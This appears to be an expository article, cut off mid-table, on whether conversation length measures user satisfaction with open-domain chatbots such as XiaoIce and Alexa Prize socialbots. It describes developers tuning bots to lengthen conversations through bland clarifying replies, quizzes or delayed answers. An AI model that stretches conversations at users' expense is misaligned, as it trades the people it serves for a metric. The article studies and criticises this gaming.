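# Conversation length as a measure of user satisfaction with open-domain chatbots

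## What conversation length measures and why developers adopted it

An open-domain chatbot is a program for conversation on any topic, with no fixed task to complete. Well-known early examples include XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014, and the "socialbots" that university teams built for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. Developers want to know whether users enjoyed talking to these programs, but most users do not answer when asked. Developers have therefore often used conversation length, the number of exchanges between user and chatbot before the user leaves, as an easily measured proxy for user satisfaction.

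Developers needed a proxy because an open-domain chatbot is hard to score directly. A flight-booking system either books the right flight or fails to. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) point out that open-ended systems have no such test in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, which describes how the Amazon team judged the socialbots. Scoring is also hard because conversation allows many plausible replies at each point. Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018) observe this in *Alexa Prize*, and add that two pairs of people with the same background and knowledge can have completely different conversations.

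Many different replies can suit the same remark, so the simplest kind of automatic scoring works poorly for open-domain chatbots. This method, borrowed from machine translation, counts the words a reply shares with a reference answer. If someone mentions a concert they went to last night, "Who was playing?" and "I can't stand crowds" are both reasonable replies, but they have no words in common. Human listeners also have trouble judging how satisfied a user is. Kim, Levy and Liu, in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, had annotators guess the user's satisfaction in 929 Alexa Prize conversations. The guesses correlated at only 0.22 with the ratings the users themselves gave, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

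### Exchanges, turns and sessions

An exchange is one user message and the chatbot's reply. Conversation length is the number of exchanges in a conversation, and duration is the time the conversation takes, in minutes. In research on spoken dialogue, "turn" usually means a single utterance by either party, while Alexa Prize papers use it for a user utterance and a bot utterance together, as Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021) explain in a footnote to *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*. Twenty turns can therefore mean either ten or twenty exchanges, depending on the literature. A session is the stretch of conversation that the developer's logging rules treat as one unit.

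An invented conversation shows how much the counts can differ. A user types "let's chat", and the chatbot greets her and asks her name. She gives it, and the chatbot asks what she has watched lately. She names a film, and the chatbot asks what she liked about it. This takes a minute. She then leaves to cook, comes back forty minutes later and says she liked the ending. The chatbot agrees, and a minute after her return she types "stop".

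| What the developer counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Single messages ("turns" in spoken-dialogue research) | 9 |
| Complete exchanges | 4 |
| Exchanges, with the final "stop" as one more | 5 |
| Average complete exchanges per session, if 30 minutes of silence starts a new session | 2 |
| Duration from first message to last | 42 minutes |

All of these counts are valid, but a reader can't use one developer's 9 and another's 4 to compare their chatbots. Small counting conventions also affect results in real data. Walker and colleagues study Athena, the Alexa Prize entry of the University of California, Santa Cruz. They count both the opening greeting and the final "stop", so a person who hears the greeting and leaves has had a conversation of length 1. Athena took about four exchanges to greet a user and ask for a name, so the researchers excluded conversations of fewer than five exchanges from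 their models. This raised the average length from around 20 exchanges to 23.7.

### From a cost to a benefit

Designers of task systems had been counting turns for years before social chatbots became popular, and they wanted the number to be low. The standard statement of this view is a framework that Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, published in 1997 for spoken systems such as telephone timetable services. (Marilyn Walker is the first author of both this paper and the Athena study.) The framework scores a dialogue as task success minus a weighted sum of costs:

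$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here κ measures how often the system and user ended up with the right information (departure city, time of day and so on), corrected for chance agreement. Each $c_i$ is something the designer wants to minimise, such as the number of turns, the elapsed time or the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. The function $\mathcal{N}$ puts all of these on a common scale by expressing each as a number of standard deviations from its mean. The weights α and $w_i$ come from a regression on users' satisfaction ratings.

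The paper's running example compares two train-timetable agents. Agent A confirms every item explicitly ("Do you want to leave from Torino? Yes or No?") and needs 23 utterances to find an evening train from Torino to Milano. Agent B includes its confirmations in the next question and needs 10. To show how the regression works, Walker and colleagues made up results for sixteen users. In these data, agent A completes the task more reliably, but agent B gets the better overall score. The number of utterances drops out of the final equation because it correlates at 0.91 with the number of repair utterances and adds little to it. Walker and colleagues thus assume that length counts against a dialogue but leave open how much. Because the users are invented, the example is not evidence about real ones, but it illustrates that a long dialogue may be unpleasant mainly because of what it contains,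 such as repairs.

Researchers have continued to count turns against a system. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020), a survey, reported that most evaluation studies in its field followed PARADISE. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on large language models, bases a fifth of its dialogue-quality score on efficiency, defined as economical use of tool calls and turns. Some recent evidence also comes from real users. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (2026), Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues fitted a PARADISE model to 32 dialogues in which programmers asked GitHub's Copilot assistant whether a medical-records program met US privacy rules. They dropped the number of turns as a predictor because it correlated at 0.98 with the number of turns of one type, which they labelled "given data". More turns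 of that type went with lower satisfaction. The sample is small, but the direction matches the assumption in the 1997 framework.

For social chatbots the sign flipped. Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, sort conversational systems by how many turns a session with them ought to last:

| System | Expected turns per session |
|---|---|
| Web search | 1 |
| Personal assistant | 1 to 3 |
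| Task completion, such as travel planning | 3 to 7 |
| Social chatbot | 10 or more |

For Shum and colleagues, a search engine that needs a second step has failed, but a social chatbot is there to meet a need for company and should keep the user engaged if it can. In one of their examples, a user asks XiaoIce what time it is. The chatbot has the answer but first replies with something else, to learn more about the user and lead the chat somewhere more interesting. It gives the time only at the end, then asks whether the user is planning a trip. Shum and colleagues present the extra exchanges as good design, although under PARADISE they would only lower the chatbot's score.

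### XiaoIce and turns per session

XiaoIce's developers at Microsoft give the fullest account of the measure in commercial use. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines conversation-turns per session, or CPS, as the average number of turns between chatbot and user in one session. The paper's sample dialogues number each user message and its reply together, so a turn here means one exchange. The developers equate a larger CPS with better engagement. They describe chat as a series of decisions in which the program either chooses a reply or hands over to one of 230 "skills" for jobs such as storytelling or weather reports, and the objective of the whole system is to make the choices that maximize expected CPS. In practice, the team pursued this by trial and error, adding a new skill nearly every week.

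The developers knew that CPS could be manipulated. A bland reply that invites an answer, such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", can lengthen the current conversation. They therefore averaged CPS over millions of active users and a long period, typically one to six months. They argue that few people return to a bot that always talks like this, so both its CPS and its number of active users would eventually fall. Useful skills would have the opposite pattern, shortening sessions at first because the user gets the weather report and is done, but building trust later.

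The argument is reasonable, but the average captures less than it seems to because CPS covers only the sessions that take place. If a user gets bored and never returns, the average need not fall. Her departure would reduce the number of active users, which the team tracked alongside CPS. The textbook *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) makes a related distinction for information systems, where sessions per user are the sign of long-term engagement and turns per session are only the short-term signal.

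XiaoIce's average CPS and its number of active users did not always rise together. Average CPS was 5 at the launch in May 2014, 19 with the third version in August 2015 and 23 with the fourth a year later. It then stayed at 23 through the next two versions, while the number of active users grew from 150 million to 660 million. Zhou and colleagues had added skills that tend to shorten sessions, and they credit better empathy models with keeping CPS steady. CPS was also too coarse to judge a single skill, so they monitored how many people used each skill and how often.

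XiaoIce's developers compare its average of 23 turns per session with 14.6 for Alexa Prize socialbots and 9 for conversations between humans in their own user study. The comparison is hard to interpret because the socialbots were voice-only and randomly assigned, whereas XiaoIce's users mostly typed and had chosen to come back. XiaoIce's average is also more than twice the human one, so the measure may reflect something besides the quality of the company. The longest session on record ran to 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours. The developers set a 30-minute timeout on sessions to protect users' health, which seems at odds with treating longer conversations as better.

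### The Alexa Prize as a measuring instrument

XiaoIce's users had chosen it themselves, so the Alexa Prize, which Amazon announced on 26 September 2016, came closer to a controlled comparison. A person who said "Alexa, let's chat" to an Amazon device heard a brief introduction and then talked to a randomly selected, unidentified socialbot from among the competitors, which numbered fifteen in the first year and eight in the second. Because users could not choose a bot, a difference in average length or rating between two bots is unlikely to come from a difference in their audiences. Users could leave at any time by saying "stop", after which Alexa asked for a spoken rating from 1 to 5 and invited comments.

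The wording of the rating question changed over the years. In 2017 Alexa asked, on a scale of one to five stars, "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) gives a 2018 version that kept those words but dropped the preamble about stars. By 2021, according to the Athena study, the question was "how interested are you in talking to this socialbot again?" Kim and colleagues also quote a form without "again", which would make it a question about the conversation just finished. The other versions ask about a future conversation, so someone who had a pleasant ten minutes but doesn't want to repeat them could honestly give a low score.

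Amazon's "grand challenge" called for a coherent and engaging conversation of 20 minutes with an average rating of at least 4. Conversations with the public were far shorter. In 2018 the average rating reached 3.61, but the median conversation lasted 2 minutes 18 seconds and the average one had 14.6 exchanges. In the 2020–21 semi-finals, Athena had an average rating of 3.62 and an average conversation length of 2.12 minutes, roughly a tenth of the target.

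Conversations in the finals lasted much longer, but their durations measure something different. The 2017 winner, the University of Washington's Sounding Board, averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds in its final, with a rating of 3.17. In the 2018 finals, as Khatri and colleagues describe them, one person talked to the socialbot while three judges listened, and the conversation counted as over once a majority of the judges had signalled that it should end. The duration therefore depended on the judges' patience, and the person talking had no control over it.

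Conversation length was part of the target, but finalists were chosen mainly by customer ratings. Ratings determined the 2018 finalists. In the third competition, the three socialbots with the highest average ratings advanced automatically, according to Amazon's *Announcing the Alexa Prize SGC3 finalist teams*, and two more advanced on broader criteria that included ratings and the range of topics.

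The socialbot competition ran five times: in 2017, 2018, 2019–20, 2020–21 and 2023. The fifth edition appears to have been the last, though a formal announcement of its end is hard to find. Amazon gave first prize in that edition to a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, whose paper, *GauchoChat* (2023), describes a socialbot that relies mainly on a generative language model for its replies. In 2018 many teams still relied on separate modules for separate topics, such as films or sports. Most of what the Alexa Prize established about length therefore concerns an older kind of chatbot than those people use in 2026.

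### The assumption and its appeal

All these uses of length assume that people who enjoy a conversation continue it. This assumption can be stated more exactly using the stopping probability, the chance that the user ends the conversation after a given reply. If this probability has the same value $p$ after every reply, the expected conversation length is $1/p$ exchanges. A chatbot that loses 10% of its remaining users at each reply will average 10 exchanges, and one that loses 5% will average 20. With real users, the probability varies. Many Athena conversations, for instance, consist of a single exchange, apparently because people had started the socialbot by accident. Still, anything that lowers $p$ lengthens the conversation, so length tracks enjoyment only if enjoyment is the main influence on $p$. An unanswered question or a request that the user has to repeat might also lower $p$.

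Walker and colleagues think length is an especially sensible measure in the Alexa Prize because real users chose when to stop. When paid testers must complete a set number of exchanges, completing them doesn't show whether the testers were satisfied.

Length takes no extra effort to collect and is available for every conversation, including the roughly 80% of Athena's conversations that ended without a rating. Surveys irritate people when they come too often, and Kim and colleagues mention caps on how frequently a system may ask for feedback. Software can also count exchanges while the user is still talking, whereas a rating arrives only after the conversation ends.

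Amazon's evaluators adopted the number of turns and the duration of a conversation as indicators of engagement in the first competition. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that a socialbot that misunderstands its user can add turns through clarifications, and may frustrate the user. They examined a random sample of conversations and concluded that the effect was negligible. That conclusion applies to the socialbots of 2017 and would need to be rechecked for any chatbot whose developers had tuned it to increase the number of turns.

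## Whether longer conversations receive higher ratings

In the Alexa Prize, conversation length correlated strongly with user ratings when socialbots were compared with each other, but only weakly among conversations with a single socialbot. Venkatesh and colleagues compared the socialbots of the first competition and found a correlation of 0.81 between median conversation duration and ratings. Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, found a correlation of only 0.11 among conversations with Alana, Heriot-Watt University's socialbot in the same competition. Walker and colleagues expected a strong correlation for Athena in 2021 and were surprised to find one of only 0.134.

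Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line relationship with length accounts for, which makes the gap look even wider:

| Data | One data point | Measure of length | Correlation with ratings | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialbots of 2017 | One socialbot | Median duration | 0.81 | 66% |
| Alana, 2017 | One conversation | Length of the conversation | 0.11 | 1.2% |
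| Athena, 2021 | One conversation | Exchanges | 0.134 | 1.8% |

Most of the explanation is in the second column. Each data point in the first row summarises thousands of conversations with one program, while each data point in the other rows is a single person's chat.

### What each study correlated

Venkatesh and colleagues never say outright that their data points are socialbots, but they almost certainly are. Median duration describes a set of conversations, and the paper calculates other measures in the same table, such as the rate of incoherent replies, once per socialbot. The significance marks also suggest a small number of data points. The table marks a correlation of 0.37 as not significant, which could not happen with thousands of conversations. (The marks don't quite fit fifteen points either, because a correlation of 0.40 in another column counts as significant, so the exact number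 is uncertain.)

The correlation of 0.81 is imprecise because it comes from only fifteen socialbots. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.93. Across bots, the relationship between conversation length and ratings is still probably strong.

Venkatesh and colleagues take the result to indicate that "longer conversations have a higher probability of higher ratings", but a comparison of bots can't establish a claim about individual conversations. Their paper also includes a better test, a model trained on about 60,000 conversations to predict each user's rating from the duration, the number of turns, the words both sides used, the overlap between the user's words and the bot's, and the bot's response time. The predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the real ratings, so they explained about 12% of the variation. All these features together explained far less of the variation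 in ratings between single conversations than duration alone explained between bots.

The 0.81 coefficient also refers to minutes. Venkatesh and colleagues write that the number of turns correlated highly with ratings too, but they give no coefficient. The two measures can diverge because a socialbot that speaks in long paragraphs adds minutes without adding exchanges. In the paper's worked example of its scoring system, six of the seven bots reach the top band for median turns, but only two reach it for median duration. Two of the six are outside the top band for user ratings. The measures also diverged between the first two competitions, when the number of turns rose by 20–25% and duration by 35–40%. Khatri and colleagues conclude that the 2018 conversations were more meaningful, with more said in each turn, but wordier bots would produce the same numbers.

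For Alana, each data point is a single conversation, and more than 100,000 conversations had ratings. Shalyminov and colleagues write that their analysis could not show any relationship between length and rating. That is slightly too strong, because the relationship is very weak but real. In a sample of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.01.

The Athena correlation of 0.134 comes from about 32,000 rated conversations, and it may slightly overstate the relationship between length and ratings. About 5,000 Athena conversations contained only the greeting, and all of them received a rating of 1. Including these would raise the correlation, because the shortest conversations would all have the lowest score. It is unclear whether Walker and colleagues excluded the shortest conversations before calculating the correlation. If they didn't, the correlation among people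 who actually talked to Athena could be even lower.

The length of a single chat can be a poor guide to its rating. Two of the paper's sample conversations, which the team recorded with students, both lasted 41 exchanges. In one, the user talked happily about Captain Marvel and reading a comic book every week, and gave a rating of 5. The other user gave a 1 after Athena kept bringing up the cast and director of *Black Panther*, even though the user hadn't seen it and had twice answered "i don't care".

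### Why both figures can be right

A simple invented example shows how a strong correlation between bots can coexist with a weak one between conversations. Three bots have four conversations each:

| Bot | Lengths, in exchanges | Ratings, in the same order | Average length | Average rating | Correlation within the bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
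| B | 6, 10, 14, 18 | 1, 5, 4, 2 | 12 | 3.0 | 0.14 |
| C | 8, 12, 16, 20 | 2, 5, 4, 3 | 14 | 3.5 | 0.20 |

The correlation between conversation length and rating is 1 when only the averages are compared, since the average rating rises by half a point with every two additional exchanges. The correlation is 0.14 for bot B alone and 0.26 for all twelve conversations pooled.

If we reverse the order of the ratings in each row, A's become 2, 3, 4, 1. The averages stay the same, so the correlation between bots is still perfect. But the correlation within every bot is now negative, and in the pooled data it is about −0.05. A correlation between bots therefore doesn't show whether longer conversations with the same bot receive higher or lower ratings.

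The general rule is that the covariance of length $L$ and rating $R$ over all conversations splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(L,R) = \operatorname{Cov}(\bar L_b, \bar R_b) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(L,R \mid b)\big]$$

Here $\bar L_b$ and $\bar R_b$ are the average length and rating for bot $b$. The first term on the right compares bots with each other. The second compares conversations within each bot and averages the results. Venkatesh and colleagues' figure of 0.81 relates to the first term, though it uses median durations instead of averages. The Alana and Athena figures relate to the second.

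With real data, the averages are informative because they cover so many conversations. Individual ratings in 2017 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a five-point scale, but the average of 10,000 such ratings has a standard error of only 0.015. A difference of a tenth of a point between two bots is therefore easy to detect. Random assignment also gave each bot a similar mix of generous and harsh raters, and of people with plenty of time and people in a hurry, so these differences add almost no noise to the averages even though they add a lot to any single conversation.

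Noise in the ratings can't fully explain the difference, though. Walker and colleagues' best model predicted Athena's ratings with a correlation of 0.37, so at least that much of the ratings is systematic. Dividing 0.134 by 0.37 gives an upper limit of about 0.36 for the correlation between length and the systematic part of the ratings, still far below the 0.81 for the fifteen bots of 2017. Part of the remaining gap presumably comes from users who leave for reasons unrelated to the bot. Another part arises because all the Athena conversations were with broadly the same program, whereas the fifteen bots ranged from good to poor.

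### Ranking bots and judging conversations

The two correlations are useful for different decisions. If a developer has several quite different chatbots, assigns users to them at random and collects thousands of conversations with each, average or median conversation length is a reasonable guide to which one users will rate highest. If we treat length and rating as normally distributed and ignore ties, a correlation of 0.81 means roughly that the bot with longer conversations also has the higher rating in about 80% of pairs.

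The same conversion for Athena's 0.134 gives 54%. If you compare two conversations with the same bot and guess that the user in the longer one was happier, you will be right only slightly more often than if you tossed a coin. Length is a poor way to tell whether a particular user enjoyed a conversation or to find conversations that went wrong. A developer who trains a model to treat long conversations as good examples is relying on this weak relationship and hoping that a lot of data will make up for it.

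Developers often change one thing about a chatbot, see that conversations get longer, and want to know whether users like the new version better. The 0.81 correlation doesn't show that they do, especially if the change was meant to add exchanges. It also comes from comparing programs, but the 2017 bots were built by separate teams and differed in nearly everything, including speech handling, topics and how often they made mistakes. A bot that was better overall would tend to have both longer conversations and higher ratings.

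### Length from errors and games

Averaging removes differences between users, but not the effects of anything a bot does to all of them. A bot that constantly misheard people, for example, could have long conversations on average because users had to repeat themselves. Venkatesh and colleagues judged this effect negligible, but they don't report their sample size or count the wasted turns. As a further safeguard, they recruited over 2,000 Alexa users to rate how engaging more than 10,000 conversations were. These users gave lower ratings than users in general, averaging 2.4 against 3.0, but their ratings still correlated at 0.77 with median duration.

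The paper's correlation table supports the claim more strongly than the sample does. The rate of incoherent replies correlated at −0.88 with user ratings. If duration correlates at 0.81 with the same ratings for the same bots, then the correlation between duration and incoherent replies must be between −0.99 and −0.43. Bots that made more mistakes must therefore have tended to have shorter conversations. In 2017, mistakes seem to have driven people away more than they kept them talking.

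This holds for the averages, but individual conversations could still be long for bad reasons. Shalyminov and colleagues found that some of Alana's longest conversations consisted of users repeating themselves, and they removed the longest 5% from their training data partly for this reason. The effect was too small to change a ranking of bots, but it mattered to a team that wanted to learn from individual conversations.

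Teams could also lengthen conversations on purpose. Khatri and colleagues describe two spikes in the number of turns during the 2017 competition, one at the end of the semi-finals and one in late September. Both came when teams added games and quizzes to get longer conversations and higher ratings. Amazon told the teams to remove them each time, and banned the technique in 2018. Users may well have enjoyed the quizzes, but the extra turns were weak evidence that the bots had become better at conversation, which Amazon wanted to measure. Every turn of a quiz includes a question and gives users an obvious reason to stay for the next one.

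Despite these problems, duration compared well with the alternatives. Amazon's evaluators also combined ten measures, including user ratings, error rates, topic variety, duration and number of turns, into a single score for each bot. That score had a correlation of 0.66 with user ratings, compared with 0.81 for median duration alone. The size of a bot's topical vocabulary barely correlated with ratings, at 0.07. The rate of incoherent replies correlated with ratings more strongly than duration did, but someone had to read the replies to calculate it.

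### Ratings that rise and then fall

*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) plots user ratings against the number of turns in conversations with Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford University's entry in the 2019–20 competition. Ratings rose with the number of turns up to a point and then dropped, as they do for each bot in the invented example. Ratings followed the same pattern as the number of distinct people, films and other things mentioned increased.

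Paranjape and colleagues suggest this happened because Chirpy Cardinal had limited content, so that after enough turns a user had heard most of it and the conversation stopped being novel. They contrast their result with the positive correlation that Venkatesh and colleagues had found, but the two don't really conflict, since the curve describes conversations with one bot and the correlation compares many bots.

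The curve has other possible explanations. Elsewhere in the paper, Paranjape and colleagues say that replies from neural language models of that period got worse and less consistent over a long conversation. Chirpy Cardinal used such a model, GPT-2, for part of its chat, so long conversations may have contained worse replies as well as fewer new ones. The users who had the longest conversations are also different people from those in the middle of the curve. Someone who talks to a voice assistant for a very long time may be testing it, or may be a child, and could rate it differently as a result. The curve alone therefore doesn't show that any one user's enjoyment rose and then fell. A developer could test whether a lack of content was the cause by adding more, which should then move the peak to a higher number of turns.

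An ordinary correlation coefficient is also misleading for a curve like this, because it only measures how well a straight line fits. If ratings rise steeply and then fall, the coefficient can be near zero even when length and ratings are closely related. The Alana and Athena studies report only the coefficient, so their low figures could result from a similar curve. If so, a short conversation would be a fairly reliable sign of a low rating, but a very long one would be of little use for predicting the rating.

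The relationship between ratings and the length of individual messages is similarly complicated. In ConvAI2, a competition for text chatbots, researchers found that users who wrote longer messages gave higher ratings. Paranjape and colleagues expected the same for Chirpy Cardinal, but its ratings rose only until users' utterances averaged about 12 characters, and then fell. They suspect that the bot's design caused the drop, since many of its questions invited short answers and it had trouble understanding long ones. Talkative users are probably engaged, but with this bot they also ran into more failures.

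### Ordinary users from 2017 to 2023

In *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, a later Amazon paper, Gabriel, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ratings of individual conversations are hard to predict, but report that over several years of the competition, socialbots with longer conversations have had higher average ratings. They give no coefficient, and they measure length differently from Venkatesh and colleagues. Their main figure is the 90th-percentile duration, the time that only the longest tenth of conversations exceed, which they treat as a proxy for how long the bot can hold a dedicated user's interest. It usefully leaves out the many people who leave within a minute or two, though a tenth of users is a small and unusual group.

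Average ratings and conversation durations also both rose from one competition to the next. *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's account of the first competition, reports that the fifteen socialbots had an average rating of 2.87 and a median duration of 1 minute 35 seconds by the end of the 2017 semi-finals. A year later, the median was 2 minutes 8 seconds and the average rating was about 10% higher. From 2018 to 2020, the average semi-final rating rose from 3.19 to 3.47, and the 90th-percentile duration rose from just under 10 minutes to just over 12.

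Both fell after 2020. The table shows the best rating and the longest duration that any socialbot achieved at the end of the last feedback phase, which may come from different socialbots. *Advancing open domain dialog* provides the 2023 figures.

| Competition | Best seven-day average rating | Longest 90th-percentile duration |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 3.71 | 14 min 19 s |
| 2020–21 | 3.56 | 12 min 7 s |
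| 2023 | 3.50 | 9 min 8 s |

The order is the same in both columns, but the sizes of the changes differ. Between 2020 and 2023, duration fell by more than a third and the rating fell by about 6%. The 2018 finalists had median conversations around 40% longer than those of the 2017 finalists, but their ratings were only 5% higher. Part of this difference comes from the scale, since a rating can't go above 5 and few averages are far from the middle. Still, a developer who reports a 40% increase in length should not expect readers to infer a similar increase in satisfaction.

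Another weakness of comparisons between years is that the users change too. To check for this, Amazon kept the 2018 winner running during the next competition with refreshed data. It averaged 3.56 over seven days in June 2020, whereas the top-rated socialbot in the 2018 semi-finals had averaged 3.41. The periods aren't perfectly comparable, and the fresh data may have helped, but some of the improvement in ratings from 2018 to 2020 probably did not come from better programs. Comparisons between bots within a single competition are much less affected by this problem.

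### Judged finals

The finals should be treated separately because judges gave the ratings and, at least in 2018, decided when a conversation was over. The table lists each year's top three, with their average ratings out of 5 and average durations where those figures are readily available.

| Year | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board (Washington): 3.17, 10:22 | Alquist (Czech Technical University) | Alana (Heriot-Watt) |
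| 2018 | Gunrock (UC Davis): 3.1, 9:59 | Alquist | Alana |
| 2020 | Emora (Emory): 3.81 | Chirpy Cardinal (Stanford): 3.17 | Alquist: 3.14 |
| 2021 | Alquist: 3.28, 14:14 | Chirpy Cardinal | University at Buffalo: below 3.28, 14:45 |
| 2023 | GauchoChat (UC Santa Barbara) | NAM (Stevens Institute of Technology) | Alquist |

The 2017 results come from Amazon's research site, Amazon Science, and the 2018 results come from Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize winner is the University of California Davis*. Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020) gives the three 2020 ratings. *UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards* (2023), a report by the trade site Voicebot, gives the 2023 placings.

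Only the 2021 figures allow a comparison of rating and duration within one final. Conversations with Buffalo's socialbot lasted 31 seconds longer on average than those with Alquist, but the judges rated Buffalo's socialbot lower. Among the three winners with both figures, those with longer conversations had higher ratings, but this is weak evidence because each final had its own conditions. The table gives no duration for Emora, which has the highest rating, 3.81.

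Voicebot's report on the 2021 final, *Alexa Prize Grand Challenge 4 Awarded to Team from Czech Technical University* (2021), suggests a reason for that year's long conversations. Its writer had talked to many of the socialbots and thought they had become better at asking questions and understanding the answers. But when the writer asked a question, the conversation often broke down and the bot scrambled to ask something else. The writer compared the experience to an interrogation. This is one person's impression, but it fits that year's results. The winner's conversations were over four minutes longer than the 2018 winner's, but its rating was only 0.18 higher.

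No finalist met the grand challenge's target of 20 minutes and a rating of 4. According to Amazon's *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize*, the judges had to find at least two-thirds of a socialbot's conversations coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. Requiring both was sensible because it ruled out brief chats with high ratings and long chats with mediocre ones.

The judges also often disagreed with ordinary users about which socialbots were best. In 2018, according to Amazon's *Alexa, tell me more*, users gave their highest ratings to the Czech and Heriot-Watt teams. But UC Davis, which entered the final as Amazon's wildcard, won it. In 2020 users rated Alquist, Emora and Gunrock highest. Amazon also advanced Chirpy Cardinal as a wildcard, and it came second, while Gunrock missed the top three. In 2021 two wildcards, Alquist and the Buffalo socialbot, finished first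 and third.

An earlier comparison makes it less likely that this is because judges and users want different things from a conversation. In 2017 more than a thousand Amazon employees talked to all fifteen socialbots under the same random assignment as the public. *Conversational AI* reports that the employees' ratings were 20% lower on average, but that their ranking of the bots had a correlation of 0.93 with the public's.

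The finals compared a few bots of similar quality using a few conversations. If judges' ratings varied as much as users' ratings did in 2017, with a standard deviation of 1.5, an average of nine ratings would have a standard error of 0.5. On that assumption, the gap of 0.03 between second and third place in 2020 could easily be chance, and Emora's lead of 0.64 is the only one in the table that looks substantial. The 31-second difference between Buffalo and Alquist is no more reliable, so the one disagreement between rating and duration in the finals is very weak evidence of how the two are related.

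## What a rating and a stopping point each record

Length and rating correlate weakly among conversations with a single socialbot, at 0.11 for Alana and 0.134 for Athena. Perhaps people who enjoy a chat don't stay much longer than people who don't. But length and rating are also poor measures of enjoyment, which could hide a stronger relationship. A rating depends on who bothers to answer and how they use the scale, and a conversation can end because the user was interrupted. The effect depends on how noisy each measure is.

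### Who rates, and what the score covers

About 20% of users gave a rating in Athena's competition, and fewer than half of Alana's conversations have one. Shalyminov and colleagues' dataset has over 200,000 conversations between users and Alana, with more than 5 million turns. About 100,000 of these conversations were rated, and they contain nearly 3 million of the turns. That works out to about 30 turns per rated conversation and about 20 per unrated one, so people who left early were less likely to rate, and those who rated are not a random sample of users.

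If most of the users who left without rating were unhappy, the rated data are missing many short conversations that would have had low scores, and the true correlation is higher than 0.11. If most were content but in a hurry, the true correlation is lower.

Users who do rate give one score for the whole conversation. An Athena conversation usually covers several topics, so a user who liked the part about comic books and hated the part about films has to average the two. Walker and colleagues tried to recover a score for each topic by multiplying the conversation's rating by the number of exchanges on that topic. These scores can't show whether people stay longer on topics they like, because the formula itself gives a topic a higher score when it has more exchanges.

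Ratings vary a lot even among users who have barely spoken to a socialbot. Walker and colleagues report a variance of 2.51 for Athena conversations of fewer than five exchanges, compared with 1.85 for their training data as a whole. (The maximum variance on a 1-to-5 scale is 4, when half the users give a 1 and half a 5.) The short group includes the greeting-only conversations, and some of their ratings may be default values in the logs, since 5,000 people would be unlikely to all choose a 1. But ratings also range widely among conversations of three or four exchanges. In one that the team recorded with a student, Athena says hello and asks for a name, the student says "alexa stop", and the rating is 5.

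Some of the variation probably comes from what people expected. In *Let's Chat*, Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues (2022) analysed 8,650 conversations with a finalist from the 2021 competition. About 65% of users' queries were social, such as asking for the bot's opinion. The other 35% were functional, such as asking who directed *Jurassic Park*, and were generally associated with higher ratings. Soper and colleagues suggest that the bot may have handled functional queries better, or that users brought expectations from other bots. Either way, someone who wants a fact can get it in one exchange, give a 5 and leave, which lowers the correlation between length and rating.

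### Roving Mind: the same conversations, rated again

*Automatically Predicting User Ratings for Conversational Systems* (Cervone, Gambi and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough idea of how much a rating depends on the person giving it. The study used conversations with Roving Mind, a University of Trento team's entry in the 2017 competition. It started with 4,967 rated conversations of more than three turns from 27 days of the semi-finals. Two members of the team then rated a random sample of 100 again, from 1 to 5.

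| Who is compared | Correlation | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 0.705 | 0.66 |
| First expert and users | 0.538 | 0.97 |
| Second expert and users | 0.401 | 1.02 |

The two experts agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the users. Users also gave more extreme ratings, with 1s and 5s making up 39% of their ratings and 21% of the experts'. It isn't possible to correct for harsh and generous users, because only about 5% of all users had more than one conversation with Roving Mind.

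Across all 4,967 conversations, length correlated with ratings at 0.133, almost exactly the figure for Athena four years later. Cervone and colleagues take this to confirm that people talk longer when they are enjoying themselves. The correlation is positive, which fits their claim, but length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ratings.

The other signals the researchers tried predicted ratings even more weakly than length did. The sentiment of the user's words correlated with ratings at 0.071, and the frequency of thanking at 0.062. The average length of a user's turns correlated at −0.068, although the researchers had expected talkative users to be happier. Even a model that combined all these signals with the words users said predicted ratings only weakly, with a correlation of 0.303. Its typical error was 1.35 points, compared with 1.38 for guessing the average rating every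 time.

### How noise shrinks a correlation

If each rating is the sum of the score the user's experience deserved and a random error unrelated to conversation length, the error spreads out the ratings without changing their covariance with length. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations, so the extra spread brings the correlation closer to zero.

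The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that isn't error. If $\rho_L$ is the reliability of length and $\rho_R$ that of ratings, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_L\,\rho_R}$$

None of these studies had users rate the same conversation twice, so the reliability of ratings has to be an assumption. If it is 0.3 and length has no error, Athena's observed correlation of 0.134 implies a true one of 0.134 / √0.3, or about 0.24. Other assumptions give other answers:

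| Assumed reliability of ratings | Implied true correlation |
|---|---|
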